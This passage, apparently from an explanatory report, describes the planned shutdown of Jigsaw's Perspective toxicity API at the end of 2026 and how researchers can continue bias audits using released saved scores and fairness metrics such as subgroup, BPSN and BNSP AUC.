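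As of early December 2026, Perspective is due to close after December 31, according to Jigsaw's sunset notice. In February, Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits. It is not helping customers move to another service.

Researchers who already have access therefore have a few more weeks to repeat earlier tests. At Perspective's standard rate of one query a second, the 2025 audit's four main datasets, about 105,000 texts, would take roughly 29 hours. But the results would describe the current model, which may differ from the one the auditors tested in 2024. New tests also would not truly repeat Jigsaw's 2019 comparison of TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6.

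From January 2027, researchers will have to rely on saved scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. If a dataset has toxicity and identity labels, anyone can combine them with the scores to calculate subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, or error rates at any threshold. The release contains record numbers instead of texts, so researchers must get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

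Saved scores cover only the sentences that were sent to Perspective, so testing new word swaps, new slang or rewritten templates requires a working model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, which would let outsiders run such tests again and look for the causes of any bias they find.
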